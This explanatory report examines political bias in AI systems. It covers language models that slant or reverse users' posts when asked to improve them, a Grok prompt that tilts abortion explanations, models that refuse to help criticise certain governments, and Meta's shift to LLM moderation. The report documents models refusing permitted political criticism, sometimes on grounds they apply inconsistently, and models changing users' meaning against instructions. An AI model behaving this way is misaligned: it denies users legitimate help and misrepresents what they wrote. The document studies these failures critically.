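Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether models change what a post argues. They asked nine models to improve tweets from 2016 about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. They also asked the models to turn one-sentence arguments into posts, on topics such as gun control, the death penalty and nuclear energy. In both tasks, they instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

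To measure opinion, the researchers used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, they computed one average list for human texts in favour and another for human texts against. A new post scores close to 1 if its list resembles the "in favour" average and close to 0 if it resembles the "against" average. The final score combines five such classifiers, with more weight on the more accurate ones. It put 87% of the human tweets and 90% of the human arguments on the correct side.

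The effect of an edit is the new score minus the old one, and the researchers averaged it over posts from both sides. If a model only made every post more emphatic, supporters' scores would rise, opponents' would fall, and the average would barely change. But when the small open model Gemma 3 12B improved tweets, the average moved towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved towards "against". Most of the other models showed similar patterns. In the drafting job, posts moved towards support for gun control.

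Those averages leave out edits that reversed the original post's position, because few users would publish a post that contradicts their view. Such reversals were common, however, and mostly went in the same direction as the smaller shifts. The table shows how often they occurred with Gemma 3 12B and with GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model and the only closed one in the test.

| Topic | Gemma: support became opposition | Gemma: opposition became support | GPT-5.6 Luna: support became opposition | GPT-5.6 Luna: opposition became support |
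|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Accepting climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Abortion (tweets) | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Some rewrites clearly reversed the meaning of the original post. One tweet expressed mock alarm about ice cracking in summer and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A small Mistral model missed the sarcasm and rewrote the tweet as a sincere post tagged #ClimateAction. Another tweet asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 for president, and a Qwen model turned it into praise for experience and resilience.

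Others may be errors in the scoring. The classifiers labelled only 82% of the human tweets about feminism correctly, and they may label a polite rewrite of an anti-feminist tweet as supportive. No human readers checked the scores. In a separate experiment, the researchers told Gemma that it supported conservative or liberal views, and the scores moved in the expected directions. The scores therefore respond to opinion, but they may also respond to tone.

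### A left-wing lean or a cheerful one?

A left-wing lean would explain the results for gun control, abortion and the death penalty, but not why Gemma's edits made tweets more favourable to both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. A tendency to make tweets more cheerful might explain that, because a sneer at feminism or at a candidate starts to read like support when it is reworded to sound upbeat. Several of the pro-atheist tweets that Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduce mock religion, and an upbeat version of a joke about the crucifixion sounds like a statement of faith. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't obviously account for the gun control results.

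The researchers tested whether a model edits posts towards its own stated opinion. They had each model write a statement on every topic, scored it the same way, and compared the score with the average change the model made to people's posts. The correlation was 0.41, so stated opinions accounted for only about 17% of the variation in the edits (0.41² ≈ 0.17). The models wrote favourably about atheism but moved other people's posts against it. A developer could therefore tune a model to give balanced answers to political questions and still sell a rewriting tool that favours one side.

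The shifts occurred despite an instruction to preserve meaning, so they look more like inherited bias than bias by design. Failing to recognise a joke about climate change is closer to a simple error. But if the model misreads one side's jokes more often, that side loses more of its posts as a result.

### Do people accept what the model writes?

Writers can reject a suggestion, but small changes to a post are harder to spot than a switch to the other side, which many would surely notice. In *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues studied people who wrote with an assistant that favoured one side. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite this study and a 2026 one by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues as evidence that writing assistants can shift the opinions people express without their noticing. The title of the 2026 study, *How AI Writing Assistance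 Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, suggests that writers may also come across as having different views.

An assistant built to argue a case differs from a button that tidies up a draft. The button's changes may be too small to influence anyone, or they may go unnoticed and so influence people who would have resisted an open argument. To find out, researchers would have to give real users the edited posts and record which ones they published, which Tsirtsis and colleagues did not do.

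A model that intervenes in a discussion can also be useful. Bakker and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write statements that people with differing preferences could agree on, and Tessler and colleagues (2024) found that AI could help people find common ground while deliberating. But the participants knew they were looking for a shared position, whereas someone who clicks "improve" on an argument against gun control hasn't asked for a compromise.

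### How a small slant could build up

Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out how many small edits might affect a whole population. They adapted a model that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990. Experiments with people have since supported the original model, but without an AI between the participants. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In every round, people form a new opinion by mixing their starting opinion with the average of what their contacts seem to think.

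In the adapted version, an AI edits the posts people see from their contacts, slanting the opinions slightly. People absorb some of the slant and write posts that reflect it, and the AI then slants those posts too. The researchers compare the AI to an invisible neighbour whom everyone knows and who never changes their mind.

In the simplest case, the AI turns an opinion x into

mx + (1 − m)ν,

where m is the share of the writer's opinion that survives the edit, and ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. If the population's average opinion starts at x₀, editing everybody's posts once moves the average by (1 − m)(ν − x₀). This is the one-off shift.

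Let λ stand for stubbornness, the weight that people give to their starting opinion. From one round to the next, the average opinion x̄ changes by

λ(x₀ − x̄) + (1 − λ)(1 − m)(ν − x̄).

The first term pulls the average back towards where it started, and the second pulls it towards the AI's neutral point. The average stops moving when the two pulls cancel out. By then it has moved by the one-off shift multiplied by an amplification factor:

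(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

Suppose people give their starting opinions a weight of 0.3, the AI preserves 0.9 of each opinion, its neutral point is 0.8, and the average opinion starts at 0.40. The one-off shift is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.04. The amplification factor is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 1.89. The average rises to 0.428 after one round, 0.446 after two and 0.457 after three, and levels off at about 0.476, whereas without the AI it would have stayed at 0.40.

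The network doesn't always amplify the slant. If people gave their starting opinions a weight of 0.5, the factor would be 0.91, so the final shift would be slightly smaller than the one-off shift. Weak edits get the largest factors, so a large factor doesn't necessarily mean a large change in opinion. If the AI preserved only half of each opinion in the main example, the factor would fall from 1.89 to 1.08, but the final average would be about 0.615 instead of 0.476.

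The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn, that each person has as much influence on others as others have on them, and that the same AI edits every post. It also assumes that the edits follow the simple rule above, whatever the writer's opinion.

### What the simulations add

The researchers relaxed some of these assumptions in computer simulations. They used a real network of 81,306 Twitter users with about 1.8 million follower connections, and ran smaller experiments on Facebook's network and a larger network from Google Plus. They estimated the AI's effect from Gemma's actual edits on each topic, and let only some users adopt the AI.

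In one simulation about abortion, the population started slightly opposed. The more users adopted the AI, the further the average moved towards support. When 60% of users adopted it, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift, depending on how stubborn people were and how evenly opinion was divided at the start. The shift itself was largest when people were easily influenced and the AI favoured a side that was only just in the minority.

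These results come from simulations, and nobody observed a real population changing its mind. The follower connections were real, but the researchers assigned the opinions at random and used a formula to update them. The adopters accepted every edit, and the simulations left out news, elections and rival AI tools. They also assumed that when a post's score changes, readers' impression of the writer's opinion changes by the same amount. But Gemma 3's scores can jump when a clumsy sentence becomes a clear one, and a reader who understood the clumsy version might see no change of opinion.

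The 8.9 figure therefore applies to the mathematical model under its most amplifying settings and is not a forecast for any platform. The simulations do weaken the argument that a slant too small to matter in a single post must be harmless across a platform. The nine models in the editing experiments mostly leaned in the same directions, so rival tools may not cancel out one another's slants.

### What Grok adds to a post about abortion

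X publishes the prompt behind "Explain this post", so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce the feature and test which of its instructions mattered. They chose 78 abortion tweets from 2016 that were still online, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. They sent each tweet to Grok 4.1 Fast five times. Each reply contained three single-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170, and GPT-5.4 labelled each claim pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

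When a tweet was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported its position, 10% opposed it, and the rest were neutral. When a tweet was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and only 4% opposed it. The researchers define support bias as

P(pro-life claim | pro-life tweet) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice tweet).

Grok was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to back a pro-life tweet than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points. It also contradicted pro-choice tweets slightly more often, by about 4 points.

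This difference alone wouldn't prove that Grok was biased, because the pro-life tweets might have contained more statements that invite supporting facts. To check, the researchers removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time and ran the tweets again. Under the third guideline, Grok should provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" and remain objective. ("Based" is internet slang for holding unpopular opinions without apology.) Including this guideline raised the support bias by 0.20. Without it, neither the support bias nor the tendency to contradict pro-choice tweets was statistically significant.

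The tweets were the same with and without the guideline, so their content can't explain the increase. A slant in GPT-5.4's labelling is also unlikely to explain it, since GPT-5.4 labelled both sets of claims. This is therefore unusually direct evidence of bias by design, whether or not X intended the result. But the guideline doesn't mention abortion, so Grok must have learned in training to connect "based" insights and challenges to the mainstream with pro-life claims.

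Among the other guidelines, an instruction to include only relevant and interesting context produced more neutral claims, while one asking for scientific studies and data produced more claims that took a side. Operators therefore can't assume that asking for evidence will make explanations more balanced.

The audit covers one topic, one version of Grok and a small set of old tweets, and it measures what Grok wrote rather than its effect on readers. The researchers note that in other experiments, models have changed people's political opinions by supplying facts and evidence for one side, as many of Grok's claims did. They doubt that current EU law would prevent this kind of slant.

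### Posts that a model won't write

A model can also affect a debate by refusing to help one side take part. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) measures how often models refuse to criticise governments. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, put the same requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

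The requests concerned leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising those in authority. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board's requests for each target included a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, and it repeated every request five times. It sent all the requests in English from an internet address in Australia in March 2026 and collected 13,524 responses.

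The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about targets in the restrictive countries, compared with 14% in the others. Responses that contained no criticism, such as a flattering limerick, counted as refusals. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries. The study covered only ten places, so this estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 27.

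The difference didn't extend to every kind of request. When asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, the models declined 41% of the time for both groups. They also refused nearly all requests to justify or satirise violence, wherever the target was. A general reluctance to discuss restrictive countries therefore can't explain the gap, which concerns help with political criticism.

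When the models did answer a question about protest, they more often said that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government. The model's reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those answers, compared with 12% for the other governments, and the answers usually didn't praise the government. It is sensible to warn somebody in Bangkok that insulting the king could lead to prison, but the same caution makes much less sense for a user in Australia, where the flyer would be legal.

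Models sometimes justified refusals with rules they didn't apply consistently. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes on the grounds that it wouldn't write one about any political leader. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. The Oversight Board cautions that such explanations don't reliably show why a model refused.

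The Board could not determine the cause. It had switched off the cloud services' extra safety filters, so the refusals came from the models themselves. They could reflect training text, later tuning or deliberate restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports on a *Nature* study that found Chinese state-controlled media in training data, and evidence that it can influence models' answers about China. That would make part of the gap inherited bias, but it wouldn't explain the refusals about Thailand or Saudi Arabia.

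Speech laws don't explain all of the refusals. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet the models refused to criticise its leaders and institutions more often than those of one of the five countries with restrictive speech laws. The models may have learned to treat anything close to a dispute with China as sensitive.

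## How do unequal errors become unequal voice on real platforms?

Many platforms count removals against an account and suspend it after several. Wrongful removals can therefore contribute to an author's suspension, and a small difference between two groups' error rates can become a large difference in the share of each group that is suspended.

### Three strikes

Suppose a platform suspends an account after three removals, and two people each write 100 harmless posts. The system wrongly removes 0.5% of harmless posts by the first person's group and 1% of those by the second's. For a false positive rate q and n posts, the chance of at least three wrongful removals is

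1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ − ½n(n − 1)q²(1 − q)ⁿ⁻²,

where the last three terms are the chances of no removals, one and two. The result is about 1.4% for the first person and 7.9% for the second, so a twofold gap in errors becomes a more than fivefold gap in suspensions. It grows because a suspension takes three errors, and each is twice as likely for the second person.

As errors become rarer, the gap approaches 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals below 0.1% of everything people post on Facebook and Instagram. At error rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the three-strike rule would suspend only about one person in 51,000 from the first group and one in 6,700 from the second, nearly an eightfold gap. Over a long enough period, the gap closes again because most people in both groups reach three strikes. After 1,000 posts at the original rates, 88% of the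 first group and 99.7% of the second would have done so, unless old strikes expired.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so one wrongful removal doesn't change the chance of another. Real errors probably cluster, because people repeat themselves and a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the second group's 1% error rate comes entirely from the tenth of its members who often use a reclaimed slur, and the system wrongly removes 10% of their posts. It would suspend nearly all of them, or about 10% of the group instead of 7.9%. Extreme clustering would instead reduce suspensions. If the system removed every post by 1% of the group and none by anyone else, it would suspend only that 1%.

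Appeals can also widen the gap. If they reverse half of the first group's wrongful removals but only a quarter of the second's, the rates that count towards a suspension become 0.25% and 0.75%. The chances of three strikes are then 0.2% and 4.0%, so members of the second group are about 19 times as likely to get three strikes.

### When people go quiet

People whose posts have been removed may write less, leave the platform, or disguise their words, for example by typing "unalive" for "kill". Later training data may contain less of their ordinary speech, so the next model has fewer harmless examples to learn from and flags the group's posts even more.

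The last link in this loop has the best evidence. Dixon and colleagues' retraining experiment showed that a shortage of harmless examples can cause over-flagging. There is also good evidence that filtering can reduce how much of a group's speech remains. C4's blocklist did this to African American English (AAE), but it removed web pages from a training corpus, not posts from a platform.

How people react to moderation is less certain. Ng and colleagues note that people in Southeast Asia mix languages to evade it, but some of them are presumably hiding real abuse. Missed abuse could drive people away too. APC describes a survey of LGBTQ+ activists and organisations after X cut its safety teams, in which most respondents saw more hateful speech and many said reporting it achieved little. Those findings don't show whether respondents stopped posting. Because the evidence for each link comes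 from a different system, it doesn't show the whole loop at work on any one platform.

Moderation errors may also feed back into models more directly, through the training labels. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises *Financial Times* reporting, Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If those reviewers wrongly upheld the removal of a joke in AAE, the next model would learn their mistake as the right answer. A group that seldom appeals would also supply few corrections.

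Silence distorts opinion analysis even when a model labels every post correctly. Suppose 1,000 residents each post once about the clinic's closure. Of the 200 who belong to a minority, 80% oppose it, as do 40% of the other 800, so overall opposition is 48%. If half of the minority has stopped posting, measured opposition falls to 44%. Labelling posts by hand can't correct this, because the missing posts were never written.

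### Meta hands reviews to language models

In March 2026, Meta announced a phased move to more advanced AI enforcement. It said its rules would stay the same and people would still make the most complex and consequential decisions, including final decisions on appeals against losing an account. The same day, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would soon reduce its use of outside firms, which had supplied many of its human moderators.

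By June, LLMs had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of the year. These figures come from the *Financial Times*, as cited by Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*. The newspaper's sources thought Meta mainly wanted to save money for its investments in AI, which Meta denies.

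Meta also recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark for moderation, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Fasching and Lelkes found that models differed widely in how severely they judged attacks on the same group. Switching models can therefore change who is protected even if the written rules stay the same, and an error rate measured on Gemini might not hold for Muse Spark.

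In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the results had been "a mess". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints that the systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that broke no rule. They also said that some teams had lost half their staff, and that people whose posts were wrongly removed found it harder than before to reach anyone who could help. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

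These insiders can see things that outsiders can't, but they are anonymous, they were speaking amid layoffs, and they gave no error rates. The same *Guardian* story cites a count by the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, and *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) repeats it. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a more than sixfold rise in the monthly rate. Wrongful takedowns may have risen that sharply, but more people may also have learned where to report them. The count doesn't establish how many takedowns were mistakes.

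Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. It said claims that its enforcement was based on politics were baseless.

### How an average can hide a worse result

Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose reviewers judge 100,000 posts, 95,000 in a language the model handles well and 5,000 in one it handles badly.

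| | Posts judged | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-read language | 95,000 | 4,750 (5.0%) | 3,850 (4.1%) |
| Badly read language | 5,000 | 250 (5.0%) | 500 (10.0%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 (5.0%) | 4,350 (4.4%) |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in the second language. A 10% rise in violations found could likewise come entirely from the first language. The figures are invented, but the employees complained of the same pattern in languages other than English.

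A percentage reduction also means little without the starting rate. A 13% reduction in errors would leave the models wrong 17.4% of the time if human reviewers were wrong 20% of the time, but only 1.74% if reviewers were wrong 2% of the time. Meta's statement gave neither the reviewers' error rate nor the models', and it didn't separate different kinds of wrongful removal, such as those of satire and spam.

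It also matters whose decisions a system is tested against. Meta says that before using a system it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. A model that corrected those reviewers' misreading of a minority's speech would score lower in that comparison.

### Two election disputes

On 17 October 2026, 17 days before the US midterm elections, Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings Coalition, a protest movement that was holding a national day of action to encourage early voting. Wallace recounts that the account was invisible for about 90 minutes. Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) reports that the organisers regained full access at 5:33 p.m. New York time, about four hours after the suspension.

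Meta apologised and first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, it said that a tool from Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, and that a security system had taken this for a bot. If so, no model had been used to assess the coalition's posts, and the suspension has little to do with inherited bias in moderation. The coalition had also received reports that people couldn't reach other posts about No Kings and early voting, which the suspension of a single account wouldn't explain.

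The Brazilian dispute was larger and concerned the 25 October runoff between President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Flávio Bolsonaro. Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta's algorithms and AI restrictions favoured his opponent. As one example, it cited the jeer "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!"), which Meta's automatic translation had turned into "Flávio future president!!" The campaign also alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts.

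On 15 October, the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (Savarese, 2026) reports that Meta denied any bias and gave separate technical explanations. Meta said one fault had frozen view counts in more than 100 countries and another had disrupted advert creation for a day. It also said a loophole in restrictions on its AI assistant had let people generate pictures of Bolsonaro for a day longer than pictures of Lula. Meta did not explain why its systems had recommended Bolsonaro's channels to users, which the court had ruled illegal.

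The court found this response insufficient and gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither candidate. Meta then listed 17 measures. Under one, a person would review any automatic block on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours, as Savarese (2026) reports in *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally*. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case, saying that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

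Leaked documents supported part of the complaint. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted, though engineers attributed the restrictions to system failures. *Novos documentos internos da Meta registram falhas no perfil de Lula* (Dias and Motoryn, 2026) describes further faults that affected Lula's Instagram account but not Bolsonaro's. Comments failed to appear, shared stories lasted only six seconds, and the account was missing from search results. An internal report dated 19 October listed at least six unresolved high-priority problems.

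If six independent faults each affected one of two candidates at random, the chance that all six would affect the same one is 1 in 32. But these faults may not have been independent, since one broken component can produce several symptoms. The engineers were also looking into complaints about Lula's account, so we would expect them to list its problems. Brazil's electoral prosecutors nevertheless argued that the errors had differed between the candidates in a way that weakened Meta's explanation. They also argued that Meta had not explained, as the court required, how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. Lula won with 51.8% of the valid votes. By early November, the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

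These cases show error and opacity but do not establish inherited bias. The No Kings suspension came from a security system, and several of the Brazilian faults concerned adverts, view counts or search. The translation error is the most likely to involve something a model learned. "Future president" is probably much more common in training text than "future prisoner", especially near a candidate's name, so a model might produce it for any politician. A tester could check by putting Lula's name in the same jeer. If the same error appeared with both names, it would not be specific to one candidate, although it would still flatter whichever of them people jeered at more.

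Such a test requires access to the system and a record of the version in use that week. Voters had neither when they had to judge Meta's explanations days before the vote. Wallace cites an October report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms disclose little about how their automated systems work or how they test them.

### Are human moderators less biased?

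A model with some bias could still improve on the people it replaces. Sap and colleagues' experiments found plenty of bias in human annotators, and managers can be partial as well. APC cites a 2020 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found Meta reluctant to enforce its hate-speech rules against several politicians from India's ruling party. One of them had written posts promoting deadly violence against Rohingya refugees.

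Under-staffing causes errors even when reviewers are fair. In 2018, two reviewers for all Sinhala content could not have prevented much abuse.

People often understand language better than models do. Native speakers usually did better than the open systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested, but they were labelling short test sentences rather than clearing a queue at work, so their results may be a poor guide to how an overworked contractor would perform. In the studies of political labelling, LLMs sometimes showed a party difference that people's labels didn't, and sometimes leaned the same way as people. These studies don't show that either people or models are less biased in general.

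The most useful comparison would have a platform's ordinary moderators and its model judge the same posts, and would report both kinds of error for each language and group. People from those groups would need to help decide the right answers. Meta already compares its models with human reviewers, so it could break down its results, at least by language.

Human and machine mistakes also combine differently. Moderators have different prejudices, so a second may catch what the first got wrong. If each independently misjudges a certain kind of harmless post 10% of the time, two in a row will do so 1% of the time. A model that misjudges such a post will probably do so again when it reviews the appeal. Meta lists greater consistency among the advantages of AI enforcement. Consistency helps when the rule is right and the model interprets the post correctly, but otherwise the same people are penalised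 repeatedly and their strikes add up. Moderators trained on the same guidelines also share some mistakes, so the difference is one of degree.

### What the platforms' figures reveal

Outcome data could settle some of these arguments, but the published totals are hard to use. Meta reports wrongful removals as a share of all content posted, which is hundreds of billions of items each quarter. On 200 billion items, a rate of 0.1% would mean 200 million wrongful removals. The rate also doesn't show what share of removals were wrong, which is what someone whose post was removed would want to know.

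A worldwide error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a language accounts for 2% of posts, and the system wrongly removes 1% of them, compared with 0.05% of posts in every other language. The overall rate is 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.05% = 0.069%. Meta could truthfully report fewer than one wrongful removal per 1,000 posts while speakers of that language faced 20 times the risk that other users did. Meta also disclosed that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025, but did not say in its summary whose posts were affected. All the Meta figures cited here predate the March rollout.

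Measurements of abuse also depend on labels. Meta's estimate of how much nudity and sexual activity people see on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, and the company attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and working methods. It plans to use AI for these estimates as well. If the model that measures abuse misses the same kinds of abuse as the model that removes it, that abuse will be missing from both the estimates and the removal figures.

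Some removals result from law, not error. In the second half of 2025, Meta restricted more than 27 million items that broke a country's law but not Meta's own rules, down from more than 35 million in the first half. A few countries require Meta to apply such restrictions automatically and on a large scale. Any resulting bias against a group or opinion is by design, because it follows a government's instructions.

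The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish more detail, including indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language and how many decisions they reversed after complaints. This breakdown could reveal that moderation works poorly in Maltese. But it doesn't have to cover Arabic or Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak, and it can't show differences between dialects or groups of speakers within a language.

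Reversals are a poor measure of error on their own, because they also depend on how often users appeal and win. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 harmless posts in each of two languages. Speakers of the first appeal against 400 removals and win 300 times, while speakers of the second appeal against 100 and win 50 times. The platform made the same number of mistakes in both languages, but its report would show six times as many reversals in the first. To find out whether a gap in reversals reflects more mistakes or just more successful appeals, someone has to check a random sample of removals, including those that nobody appealed.

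## Which changes to data, labels and models reduce the bias?

Developers who train a moderation model can change its data, labels or training, while operators who rent a finished model can change only the prompt and the information supplied with each post. Researchers have tested all of these changes as remedies for bias, with mixed results.

### Adding and balancing examples

If a classifier wrongly treats a word as a sign of abuse, developers can train it on more harmless uses of that word. This reduced the bias in Jigsaw's retraining experiment, but the added passages came from Wikipedia articles, which often contain the word "gay" and hardly ever contain an affectionate slur or a joke in African American English (AAE). Examples of those uses have to come from people who talk that way.

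Balancing uses the data a developer already has. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports that in a widely used collection of about 100,000 tweets, annotators had marked 84% of those in African American English (AAE) as toxic, compared with 26% of those in Standard American English. Balancing seemed necessary because a classifier trained on such data can raise its score by treating the dialect as evidence of abuse.

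In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2020) discarded White-aligned tweets from that collection until both dialects had the same number of tweets and the same mix of labels. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.7%, and the classifier still wrongly flagged AAE tweets more often than White-aligned ones. Balancing doesn't correct wrong labels, so if annotators misread a harmless joke as abuse, the classifier still learns from their mistake. Discarding tweets also wastes data, which *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) avoids by keeping every example and changing how much each one counts in training.

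Collecting new examples from native speakers costs more than reshuffling existing data, but it adds information that reshuffling can't. A small model trained on AfriHate's native-speaker labels could beat GPT-4o on average, though not at recognising hate in Yorùbá, where examples were scarce. Sabadin and colleagues note that AfriHate and the multilingual version of HateCheck both treat local collection and labelling as necessary for measuring performance at all.

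### Who labels the posts

Giving annotators context is easy, and telling crowdworkers a tweet's likely dialect made them judge AAE less harshly. Recruiting annotators from the affected community is harder. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) advertised through professional networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI. They wanted Black people, LGBTQ people and women to judge 300 posts containing one of three slurs that some members of those groups have reclaimed. Of the 54 people who signed up, 21 finished the task, and each received a $45 gift card.

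The annotators who finished disagreed widely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement was 0.21 for a sexist slur, 0.15 for an anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the n-word. Knowing who was speaking barely helped. Agreement on whether to report the post was 0.18 when the researchers asked annotators to assume that the author belonged to the group, and 0.15 when they asked them to assume that an outsider had written it.

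Some of this disagreement may be avoidable, because the annotators received no training and the posts often gave little sign of what the author intended. But interviews with seven annotators suggested that upbringing and personal experience also mattered, and training would not remove those influences. A platform that adds two Black annotators gains two informed opinions that other Black users may not share.

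### Choosing a jury

A majority vote hides disagreement among annotators and lets the largest group decide. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) keeps every annotator's labels separate and trains a model to predict how each would rate a new comment. The operator then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The software fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who match, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and takes the median result.

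Suppose a comment dismisses a religious minority's customs without insulting anyone. Ratings run from 0 to 4, and the system treats an average above 1 as toxic. The model predicts that jurors from the majority would give the comment 0.8 on average, and jurors from the minority 1.8. A jury of 12 that mirrors the original annotators might include two people from the minority:

(10 × 0.8 + 2 × 1.8) / 12 = 0.97.

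The comment stays up. With six jurors from each group, the average is

(6 × 0.8 + 6 × 1.8) / 12 = 1.30,

and the system flags it. Three minority jurors would have been enough, at 1.05.

Gordon and colleagues built their system from 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives one answer for everybody. The error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only each annotator's demographic groups was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from modelling people as individuals.

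The researchers then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool, and they changed 14% of the verdicts. The choice of jury therefore matters, but this result doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, because the method assumes that no single right answer exists.

Jury learning requires a platform to record personal details about its annotators and to recruit enough of them from every group it wants on a jury. Even this large dataset had only 54 Hispanic conservative men in its test portion. An operator could also deliberately bias the results by filling a jury with people who share its politics. Others could at least inspect the jury's makeup, whereas the result of a majority vote depends on who happened to take the labelling job.

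### Training a classifier to ignore dialect

Relabelling is expensive, so around 2020 several teams tried to keep the flawed labels and stop the classifier from using dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, while another model, the adversary, uses them to guess whether it is in AAE. The training procedure adjusts the encoder and the classifier to make this total as small as possible:

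α × (error in predicting abuse) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 50:50).

Xia and colleagues set α at 0.05, which puts nearly all the weight on hiding the dialect. If the adversary can only guess at random, the dialect can no longer be inferred from the numbers, so the abuse classifier can't rely on it.

On the collection of 100,000 tweets, the share of harmless AAE tweets that the classifier labelled offensive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On a smaller collection, the share rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, but this amounts to only about two tweets, because annotators had marked 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set as toxic, leaving 49 harmless ones. The adversary could still partly predict the dialect throughout. When the researchers trained for longer, the classifier became much worse at detecting abuse because the labels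 overlapped so much with the dialect.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared other automatic methods on the larger collection. One method trained the full classifier alongside a small model whose only input was a tweet's estimated dialect, so that the classifier gained little from learning the same pattern again. Another trained the classifier on only the hardest-to-learn third of the tweets. The last column of the table shows the share of tweets flagged for African American authors divided by the share flagged for White authors, based on tweets by people who had stated their race.

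| Method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | F1 score on all tweets | Flag rate, African American authors ÷ White authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 92.3 | 1.74 |
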